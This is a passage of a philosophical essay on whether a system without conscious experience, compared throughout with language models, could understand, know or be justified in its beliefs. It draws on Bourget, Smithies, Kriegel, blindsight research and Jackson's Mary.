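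Bourget (2021) gives a different reply in his draft book, *Grasping*. He accepts that much thinking is unconscious and claims only that thinking that grasps its content must be conscious. He compares consciousness to a computer's central processor, where the most important work takes place, and thinks that this fits the popular theory that people have a fast, automatic system of thought and a slower, more deliberate one. This reply makes his view compatible with the evidence, but it also concedes a lot. The unconscious process that chose the right meaning of "bank" responded reliably to what the sentence was about. If it did so with empty thoughts, then empty thoughts can do some of the work for which people value understanding.

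Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi go further and say that understanding does not require experience at all. They separate the structure of meaning, which consists of relations among concepts in context, from the experience of meaning. In their view, a system understands if it is sensitive to that structure. To show that the structure can exist without the experience, they use the mathematical idea of a group. Mathematicians defined it consciously, but the definition had consequences that nobody had yet thought of. They say that language models show sensitivity to structure when they translate an unpublished poem or complete an unfamiliar text, whereas a program that strings random words together does not.

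The example of groups does not fully support their claim. It shows that a structure can have properties that nobody is aware of, but a structure is not a thinker. A library also contains many unnoticed relations among ideas and does not understand them. The example of the poem is more relevant, because a translator has to respond to relations among words in a new context, but a critic can still ask whether responding to them is enough for understanding. A thermostat responds to temperature but does not understand heat, so they need a kind of sensitivity rich enough to exclude thermostats. They would probably answer that a thermostat cannot connect temperature with anything else. That is plausible, but it makes their view very similar to an ability account.

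They also disagree with Bourget about Mary. They say that when she sees red, she gets a new way of accessing information whose structure she already understood, and that experience enriches her understanding but is not its basis. If they are right, Z could understand everything that Mary understood in her room, including a lot about colour. But if a friend asked Mary before her release whether she understood what red was like, it would be natural for her to say no, and she would lack the same thing whether we called it "access" or "meaning".

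Bourget also considers the objection that people naturally say language models understand them without thinking the models are conscious. He replies that people who know nothing of marine biology naturally call whales fish. Designers built the models to imitate human abilities, so we should expect a superficial likeness, and he uses "grasping" for whatever underlies the human examples. He adds that machines can reason without calcium ions, but nobody concludes that calcium does nothing in the brain. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from AI that experience plays no part in human thought. But the calcium example also helps his opponents, because a part can be essential to the way people do something without being essential to doing it, just as people need muscles to lift things but forklifts don't.

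### The feeling of understanding

People sometimes feel that they understand something when they don't, which seems to be a problem for any theory that bases understanding on experience. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale learned to use a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the way something works, then rated 48 things, including zips, flush toilets and helicopters.

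Next, the students wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each of four devices worked and rated their understanding of it again. They also answered a question that required detailed knowledge of each device, gave another rating, and finally read an expert's explanation. On average, their ratings dropped after they tried to explain the devices, and they were still lower after the question. The students had initially overestimated how well they understood the devices. Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern in a second experiment with 33 undergraduates.

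The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as geographical facts, film plots and procedures like baking, so general overconfidence does not fully explain it. Rozenblit and Keil also found that the drop tended to be larger for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. This suggests that people may mistake being able to see or picture a device for knowing how it works.

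Bourget can accept these results because he distinguishes experiencing a proposition from feeling that one understands it. To grasp that one sphere is vastly bigger than another, you have to experience it as vastly bigger, and a feeling of insight is neither required nor enough. A student who felt sure that he understood a zip may have pictured the slider and the teeth without experiencing how the slider forces the teeth together. On Bourget's theory, he had the feeling of understanding but a very incomplete grasp of how the zip works.

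The distinction is sound, but the experiments still raise a difficulty for how Bourget supports his theory. He says that people in his examples can point to the moment when they finally "got it". Rozenblit and Keil's students would have said that they "got" zips. When Tara looks at the drawing and says that she now appreciates how big the sun is, we need some way to tell whether her grasp has improved or only her feeling of having one. The mismatch between the basketball and the apple seed shows that someone can feel enlightened by a comparison even when its scale is off by a factor of several.

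The obvious way to check Tara's grasp is to ask her to draw the earth next to a sun of a different size. Rozenblit and Keil similarly checked their students by asking for explanations. If we use such tests to decide whether someone has grasped something, an ability theorist will say that they measure the grasp itself. Bourget can reply that they are only evidence of it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. But we can check a thermometer against other signs of fever, and it is hard to say what else would reveal Tara's grasp when her report and her drawing disagree.

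### Whether fluent conversation is evidence of experience

If Bourget is right, a fluent answer shows that a system grasps what it says only if it also shows that the system has experiences. A public dispute over whether it does began in June 2026, when the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published the essay "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious". The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness*, published in Slow Boring. He thought Chiang made some good points about AI but had no account of what consciousness is, and so could not say whether AI has it.

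Yglesias compares the question of whether language models are conscious with the claim that a duck is a dinosaur. Someone who doubts the claim needs to know what makes something a dinosaur, and facts about ducks alone will not convince them. Biologists classify dinosaurs by descent, and ducks descend from the right ancestor. He thinks facts about language models likewise cannot settle whether they are conscious until someone says what consciousness is. He cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner's remark that the mystery around a thinking machine already surrounds a thinking man.

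This demand is too strong as a general rule, since Block could reject a definition of intelligence without having a better one. Chiang's conclusion could likewise be justified without a theory of consciousness if language models were as clear a case as bricks. But Yglesias is right that they are not, because language models show some of the signs that lead us to attribute experience to people, while bricks show none.

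Yglesias favours Daniel Dennett's functionalism, which holds that a silicon mind that did everything a human mind does would be conscious in whatever sense the human mind is. He says that we understand other people's behaviour best by treating them as having intentions, and that the same is now true of chatbots. He doubts that existing models quite qualify as conscious, because their memory works so differently from ours. But he thinks that as talking to a chatbot becomes more like talking to a very patient person, we should assume that the chatbot's experience is like that person's.

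That it is useful to treat a chatbot this way is only weak evidence that it has experiences. It also helps to think of a chess program as wanting to protect its queen, and few people conclude that the program feels anything when it loses it. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by conscious people, including their descriptions of pain, boredom and joy. We would expect it to write well about such things whether or not it felt them, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. Hoel adds that models tend to make things up about themselves and change their answers when someone rewords a question. An unprompted description of experience would be much stronger evidence if it came from a system that had learned nothing from people who describe theirs.

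A philosophy teacher who commented on Yglesias's article questioned his example of patience. Boredom may help people decide when to stop one activity and start something more valuable, and a patient person puts up with it. A chatbot may have no such choices to make, and then it has no boredom to overcome. It can answer the same question for the hundredth time as politely as a patient person would, without being patient in the way that person is.

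Another commenter described a project in which he and his colleagues used 13 theories of consciousness to estimate how likely different systems were to be conscious. They listed traits that the theories treat as relevant and asked experts which systems had them. Under most of the theories, the evidence lowered the probability that the language models of 2024 were conscious, but under a few it raised it. The evidence against ELIZA being conscious was stronger. The estimates were very high for people and fairly high for chickens, which cannot hold a conversation.

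## Knowledge, justification and acquaintance without consciousness

If Bourget is right, Z understands nothing, but it might still know things. In a survey reported in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), only 7 per cent of computer scientists and 22 per cent of philosophers disagreed that non-human entities can know. The question was deliberately vague, so some respondents may have been thinking of dogs, which probably have experiences.

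Kriegel considers four epistemic goods: justification, true belief, acquaintance and understanding. A system without experience might have some of them and lack others.

### Whether only experience can justify a belief

If someone asks why you believe your keys are on the table, "I can see them" is usually a good enough answer. Philosophers called dogmatists think that your visual experience justifies the belief immediately, without help from your other beliefs. You could still lose the justification, for instance by learning that someone had given you a drug that causes hallucinations. Kriegel turns this view into an argument:

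1. Nobody has any justified beliefs without having some immediately justified ones.
2. Only experiences can justify beliefs immediately.
3. Therefore a being without experiences has no justified beliefs.

The reason for the first premise is that a belief can justify another only if it is itself justified. Someone who believes for no reason that the moon is made of cheese is not justified in concluding on that basis that some heavenly bodies are made of dairy products. Justification therefore seems to need a source other than belief, and nobody has to justify having an experience. Coherentists reject the premise because they think beliefs can justify one another by fitting together.

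Smithies defends the conclusion in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). Howell's review of the book quotes Smithies's claim that "zombies cannot know anything about the world", since they have no justification for believing anything. Smithies accepts that a zombie's unconscious counterpart of perception could help it find its way around. But if he is right about knowledge, Z knows nothing, however many questions it answers correctly.

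Smithies draws partly on a case that Stewart Cohen described in 1984, in which a brain in a vat has exactly the experiences you are having now. Like you, it believes that it is reading, but it is wrong. It still seems as reasonable as you are, because everything looks the same to both of you. Its beliefs are nearly all false, so reliability cannot be what makes them reasonable. Smithies concludes that you and the brain are equally justified because you have the same experiences.

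The case is better evidence that justification doesn't require reliability than that it requires experience. The duplicate shares your memories and way of reasoning as well as your experience, and any of these might explain why it seems reasonable. To show that experience is necessary, Smithies needs a case in which someone has accurate information about the world without experiencing it.

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess what is there, they are often right. In The Brains Blog's *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, Smithies compares them to someone who wakes from an operation unaware that a neuroscientist has implanted a detector in her brain. A doctor holds up some fingers behind her head, and to her surprise she guesses the number correctly. Smithies thinks she had no justification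 for believing her guess and should have suspended judgement.

He points out that people with blindsight suspend judgement until they learn how reliable they are. They have a visual problem, but they are perfectly rational. If their unconscious information justified a belief, they would be ignoring good evidence by not forming it, and so would be less than fully rational. He concludes that the information does not justify the belief.

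But these patients have a special reason for caution, because they believe they are blind in that area. Unconscious information might give them some justification, but not enough to outweigh this reason. Jonathan Najenson similarly argued, in a comment on The Brains Blog's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, that justification should depend on all of a person's evidence. If so, it can be rational for the patients to suspend judgement even if unconscious perception provides some evidence.

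Smithies also considers super-blindsight, an imaginary condition in which the patient forms true beliefs about the blind area without anyone asking her to guess. He thinks her beliefs would still be unjustified. In his view, a visual experience of an X justifies believing that there is an X and also justifies a belief about the experience, so you can work out that you have a reason for what you believe. The patient with super-blindsight has no such experience to reflect on. If her belief were justified anyway, she might be justified in believing "There is an X there, but I have no justification for believing so." Smithies finds this absurd and compares it to having another drink while believing that one shouldn't.

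### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, and the process need not be conscious. On this view, the patient with super-blindsight is justified even though she cannot say why. If Z's answers express beliefs, those beliefs are also well justified, since a system that matches experts on every question reaches its answers reliably.

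Laurence BonJour's example of a clairvoyant named Norman poses a well-known problem for this view. Norman's power is completely reliable, but he has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. Most philosophers feel that he should not trust this belief, although it is true and comes from a reliable process.

Z need not be like Norman, because it could study its record and find that it is nearly always right. Smithies accepts that a patient with blindsight can gain knowledge in this way, by reasoning that he is inclined to guess "X" and that his guesses are usually correct. But the patient knows about his inclination by introspection, and Smithies would say that Z has no justified belief to start from. So Smithies would not be persuaded by Z's record, although it removes what troubles most people about Norman.

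Other philosophers question the brain-in-a-vat example. In *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, Byrne (2021) accepts for the sake of argument that justification depends on evidence, but argues that evidence consists only of facts one knows. He imagines a detective who has good reason to think that the undergardener committed a murder. If she tells the medical examiner that the undergardener did it, she will have to take it back when the butler turns out to be guilty. Byrne reasons that people may share their evidence with others and may assert only what they know, so their evidence must be something they know.

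Smithies knows that he teaches at Ohio State University, while his duplicate in a vat teaches nowhere. On Byrne's view, they have different evidence and so are not equally justified. If Byrne is right, Smithies loses one support for his position, but Z's justification is still not established, because that would require showing that Z knows something.

Kriegel suggests there may be two kinds of justification. A belief has third-person justification if an observer who understood how it arose would see good reason to hold it. It has first-person justification if the believer has good reason to hold it from her own point of view. The reliable patient with blindsight has only third-person justification and the brain in the vat has only first-person justification, which explains why people's intuitions about the two cases conflict. The distinction also suggests that a hospital could have good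 reason to rely on Z's diagnoses even if Z had no first-person justification for them.

### Whether a zombie could have reasons of its own

Howell thinks Smithies underestimates zombies, which are much less like patients with super-blindsight than they seem. A zombie duplicate of you would say it believed the keys were on the table because it could see them. It would also distinguish seeing the keys from imagining them, since the two states would play different roles in its thinking. If its state of seeing the keys did everything your experience does, that state might justify a belief too. Howell shares the intuition that he would be "flying epistemically blind" without consciousness, but he suspects that when we imagine removing consciousness, we also imagine removing what it does.

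This seems right about strict zombies, but Z may have no states that play the same roles as ours. One would have to examine Z to find out whether it has anything that functions as perception does in us.

In *Comments on Smithies*, Raleigh notes that Smithies grants zombies unconscious representations because psychologists need representations to explain behaviour. Raleigh replies that we would equally need the notion of rationality to explain a world of zombies. Some zombie scientists would make better use of their evidence than others, and zombie jurors would weigh good and bad arguments. Smithies could say that zombies have only something resembling rationality, but Raleigh thinks he would then have to say the same about representation.

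*Unconscious Perceptual Justification* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. One possibility is that a state is conscious because of the role it plays in the mind, but the paper finds nothing in the main theories of this kind to explain why only conscious perception should justify beliefs. The other is that consciousness is something beyond any such role, in which case it is mysterious why adding it to a perception would add any justification. Smithies's explanation is that experience also justifies beliefs about itself. But a zombie could also keep track of its own perceptual states and report them accurately, so he still has to say why its reports would have to be about experiences.

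### What people can do without reporting awareness

Experiments can show how accurately people respond to things they don't report being aware of. In early studies of blindsight, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested a patient known as DB. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements corresponded only weakly to the position of a flash of light, but when he reached for it with a finger, the correspondence was very clear. He also distinguished an X from an O, and vertical lines from horizontal ones, well above chance, and did better with larger figures.

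Some patients are right more than 80 per cent of the time while believing they are guessing, according to MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006). Their accuracy depends on what experimenters ask. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* reports that patients can locate flashes accurately but classify the same flashes as blanks when given that option.

A patient called P.S. had a different condition, in which brain damage made her unaware of the left side of things. In 1988, John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed her pairs of pictures of houses, one with flames coming from its left side. She said the houses were the same and thought it silly to ask which she would prefer to live in. When she had to choose, she picked the house without flames about 75 to 80 per cent of the time. *Unconscious Perceptual Justification* takes this as a natural example of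 unconscious perception making a decision reasonable. It may be one, but the choice alone doesn't show that she believed a house was on fire, because something about one picture might have put her off without her representing it as fire.

Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham looked for a similar separation in healthy people in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006). They used masking, in which a second image makes an earlier one harder to see. They found two conditions in which people identified the target equally well but reported seeing it more often in one than in the other. Brain scans linked the greater awareness to activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. The effect is called relative blindsight because awareness in the other condition is lower but not absent.

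Later results are mixed. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the experiment and found that the effect disappeared when the task kept a preference for one response from affecting the score. FORRT's *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* records a successful replication by Brian Maniscalco and Lau in 2016. Two studies of healthy people, *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* and *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*, found no evidence of accuracy with no awareness at all.

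### Whether blindsight is faint conscious vision

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight may consciously see a little in the supposedly blind area but be reluctant to call it seeing. Similarly, someone in the shower who thinks he may have heard the phone might say no when asked if he heard it, but guess correctly when asked if it rang. *The nature of blindsight* says that some patients do better when asked whether they were "aware" of something than when asked whether they "saw" it. Supporters of Phillips's view take this as evidence that the instructions affect what people are willing to report.

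*Seeing without Seeing* reports trial results for a patient called GR. When she could answer only "seen" or "not seen", she reported not seeing 26 of the 33 items shown in her injured field, but she identified 12 of those 26 correctly. She was right about 6 of the 7 she reported seeing. When the researchers then let her use a scale with intermediate degrees of clarity, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, as it did in her healthy field. The choice between "seen" and "not seen" had apparently hidden some faint experiences.

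A patient called SL had to judge whether a stimulus was light or dark grey. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* reports these results for her blind field:

| Stimuli | What SL reported | Share of trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Almost clear | 53.75% | 76.79% |
| Easy to tell apart | A brief glimpse | 45.31% | 65.51% |
| Hard to tell apart | No experience | 78.75% | 50.05% |

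Guessing between two answers would be right 50 per cent of the time, so SL did better than chance on this task when she reported some experience and no better than chance when she reported none. This fits Phillips's view, though the trials without experience also used harder stimuli, and GR and SL are only two patients.

*From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* gives evidence on the other side. With certain stimuli, some patients do better in their blind field than in their normal one, which would be surprising if blindsight were just weaker ordinary vision. This suggests that the information takes a different route through the brain. It doesn't show that the route produces no experience, so Phillips could accept the finding.

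Even if some blindsight is completely unconscious, it is a poor model for Z. Blindsight patients choose between a few options, usually only when asked to guess, and are often wrong. They are also conscious people who can think about their guesses, remember the results and learn how reliable they are. Their cases support the modest claim that some accurate responses do not need acknowledged experience. These cases cannot show that a system without any experience could do well at everything, or that such a system would know nothing if it did. Super-blindsight is closer to Z, but no patient is known to have it, so it is evidence about our intuitions rather than about what a mind can do.

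### Whether Z's answers could express true beliefs

Z can give true answers, but if it has no beliefs, those answers may have no value for Z. As Kriegel points out, truth is valuable to a thinker only when it belongs to something like the thinker's beliefs. If the wind blew sand into the shape of a true sentence on an empty beach, nobody would be better off as a knower.

Some philosophers argue that there can be no beliefs without conscious thought, though they accept that most beliefs are unconscious at any given time. You probably believed that 13.78 is greater than 12.34 before you read this sentence, even though you had never thought about it. In their view, this was a belief only because you were disposed to consciously judge it true if the question came up. A zombie would lack that disposition, though it could have nearly all your others.

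Whenever a rabbit is present, undetached parts of a rabbit are present too, so a brain state that responds to one also responds to the other, and it is hard to see what makes the state about rabbits. Similarly, Bob Dylan and Robert Zimmerman are the same man, but believing that Dylan won the Nobel Prize is different from believing that Zimmerman did. Some philosophers say that consciously thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of rabbit parts, and that the feeling determines which thought it is. On their view, an unconscious state gets its definite content from the conscious thought it tends to produce.

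Critics can question both halves of this explanation. A difference in feeling does not explain why one feeling is about rabbits and the other about their parts, so the same problem may arise for conscious thoughts. An unconscious system's behaviour could also distinguish Dylan from Zimmerman. Someone who has never heard the name "Zimmerman" will say that Dylan won the prize but not that Zimmerman did, and her zombie twin will answer the same way.

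Indeterminate content would also be less of a problem for Z than it appears. If it is unclear whether Z is thinking about a rabbit or about undetached rabbit parts, its thought is either true on both interpretations or false on both. The same applies to Dylan and Zimmerman. Z's thoughts might have less definite content than ours, but in these cases they would be true just as often.

Kriegel prefers another version of the argument, which draws on Tim Crane. There seems to be no answer to how many unconscious beliefs you have, because people can divide up what you believe in many equally good ways. Conscious judgements seem to be definite events, so in principle there is a fact about how many you made during lunch yesterday. If unconscious beliefs depend on interpretation in this way, only conscious ones are fully real states of the thinker. However, things can be real without having a definite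 number. Scotland's hills are real, even though nobody can say exactly how many there are, because the number depends on what counts as a separate hill.

Smithies grants that zombies have representations but says that they have only "z-liefs", which resemble beliefs but are not subject to standards of rationality. People also have unconscious states of this kind. A linguist may follow a rule of grammar whenever she speaks but reject it in a lecture, and nobody would call her irrational. Smithies explains in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* on The Brains Blog that the state guiding her speech is not a belief because it does not dispose her to judge consciously that the rule is correct.

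The philosopher Stephen Stich had offered an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness. He held that beliefs combine freely with one another in reasoning, while the linguist's grammatical state does not. Smithies answers with a case in which an unconscious representation does combine with a belief. Someone unconsciously represents a rule and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if the rule is correct. She concludes that Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to judge that the rule is correct. This does seem irrational, but the example shows only that a believer should be ready to affirm what she reasons from. Z would affirm it when asked, and the example gives no reason to think the affirmation must be conscious.

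### Mary and acquaintance

The clearest candidate for something Z lacks comes from Jackson's thought experiment about Mary. In the original 1982 version, Mary learns every physical fact about colour vision before she leaves her black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. One can reject that conclusion and still think that seeing red improved Mary's position as a knower.

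Bertrand Russell distinguished knowing facts about a thing from being acquainted with it, which means being directly aware of it. Anna Giustina holds that this awareness is itself a kind of knowledge, not just a cause of further beliefs. Kriegel illustrates her argument with two people who have the same justified true beliefs about how mango tastes, though only one of them has tasted it. The person who has tasted it seems better off as a knower, even if the experience has no further effects. If only conscious beings can be directly aware of anything in this way, Z lacks an epistemic good that it could not gain by becoming more accurate.

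Chris Ranalli extends the point to perception. A friend may be just as reliable as your own eyes about whether there is a bird's nest outside your window, but it still seems better to see the nest yourself. This example is less convincing than the mango. Seeing a nest usually tells you many things that your friend leaves out, so it is hard to be sure that we have imagined the two sources as equally informative. People may also prefer to see the nest because they enjoy looking at it.

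David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary learns no new fact but gains abilities, such as recognising red when she sees it, remembering the experience and imagining it. This ability reply would protect physicalism, because Mary could have known all the facts in her room. It does not show that an unconscious system could have all of these abilities. Z's performance includes many abilities, but Z could recognise red things with a camera and still be unable to imagine the experience of red, if imagining it means having a similar experience.

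Critics doubt that knowing what an experience is like consists in such abilities. While you look at a particular shade of red, you know what it is like to see it, but a minute later you may be unable to pick it out from similar shades. Earl Conee described the reverse case, in which a woman is able to imagine a shade she has never seen but has not yet done so. She has the ability but apparently still doesn't know what seeing the shade is like. Conee concluded that Mary gains acquaintance, which is neither knowledge of a new fact nor an ability.

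Raleigh raises a problem for anyone who thinks experiences justify our beliefs about them. If zombies are possible, the same physical causes lead both you and your zombie twin to believe that you are tasting mango. The experience then seems to make no difference to how you formed your belief, so it is hard to see how it could be your reason for it. Chalmers replies that the experience is part of the belief and does not need to cause it. Raleigh finds this possible but somewhat obscure.

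Acquaintance with a taste or colour may also be a fairly small part of knowledge. Before she left her room, Mary knew nearly everything about colour vision, and patients would have been wise to take her advice on it. Z's deficit would be similar but much wider, because Z has no experiences of any kind.

### What text conveys about the senses

Language models provide some evidence about how much a system can learn about sensory things from descriptions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word was. Others measured how much people experience a thing through smell, touch or another sense, or how much they use the hands, feet or another part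 of the body in dealing with it.

The models' non-sensory ratings were closest to people's, their sensory ratings were less close, and their motor ratings were the furthest off. Rating "flower", for instance, would require judging how much smelling and handling flowers contribute to people's idea of them. Models trained on images as well as text gave visual ratings closer to people's. This suggests that text leaves out some information about bodily life and that other kinds of input can supply part of it, as those who worry about symbol grounding would expect.

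The study measures performance, however, and its models are now old. A later model might match every human rating and still have no experience of a flower. Z would match them by definition. If Mary rated colour words exactly as other people do before leaving her room, she would still gain something by seeing red. The results therefore show which information a model has picked up, but not whether it is acquainted with anything.

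### If only truth matters

Whether Z's lack of acquaintance makes it a poorer knower depends on what has epistemic value. Veritists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that only true belief has epistemic value for its own sake, and that justification is valuable because it tends to lead to truth. Linda Zagzebski pointed out that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. On a veritist view, a true belief is likewise no better for having come from a reliable process, or from a conscious one.

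If Z is as accurate as a person and its answers express beliefs, veritism implies that the two have nearly the same epistemic standing. If Z is more accurate, it may be the better knower. Their standing might still differ if they believe different truths, since knowing how diseases spread seems more valuable than knowing a thousand telephone numbers. There may also be truths about experience that only someone who has had the experience can believe. If Mary learns such a truth when she leaves her room, Z lacks something that even a veritist values. If she gains only acquaintance or an ability, she gains nothing that a veritist values for its own sake.

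Kriegel argues against veritism with a case in which two people form exactly the same beliefs throughout their lives, one by weighing the evidence carefully and the other by accident. The careful person seems to have had the better life as a thinker. This is persuasive, but it counts against forming beliefs by luck, which Z does not do. An opponent of Z would have to compare Z with someone equally careful who is also conscious, and the intuition that the conscious one has the better life as a thinker is much weaker.

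A single standard of knowledge may also not fit every kind of thinker. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by what a system can do. They distinguish it from the worldly knowledge that people ordinarily have, and connect the two by asking how far a system's abilities draw on a structured model of the world. How much of such a model a system recovers may depend on what its tasks demand and the resources needed to build the model.

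The approach also applies to animals. A jay that finds food it hid months ago has some knowledge of where the food is, even if it cannot answer questions about it. A language model can describe how jays hide food but could not find any. Neither simply knows more than the other, and it would be odd to rank them both by exam performance. Yildirim and Paul's distinction does not depend on consciousness, so Z could in principle have both kinds of knowledge. Smithies would object that abilities and an accurate model of the world are not enough for justification, and therefore not for knowledge.

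The table sets out what equal performance would secure for a system without experience. Some goods appear twice because the theories disagree.

| Epistemic good | Does equal performance secure it? | On which theory | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Yes, if the answers express beliefs | Reliabilism | Norman's reliable clairvoyance does not seem to justify his belief |
| Justification | No | Smithies's view that it rests on experience | Howell: an unconscious state with the same role might justify too |
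| True belief | Yes | Functionalism about belief | Unconscious states may have no definite content |
| True belief | No | The view that only conscious thought gives beliefs their content | A system can be right on every reasonable interpretation of its thoughts |
| Acquaintance | No | Giustina's view that direct awareness is a kind of knowledge | What Mary gains may be only a set of abilities |
| Understanding | Yes, if performance includes new cases | Hills's ability account | Someone could reason well about colours without grasping what they are like |
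| Understanding | No | Bourget's phenomenal theory | A vivid experience can leave someone unable to use what she grasps |
| Overall standing | Very nearly | Veritism | How a thinker reaches the truth also seems to matter |
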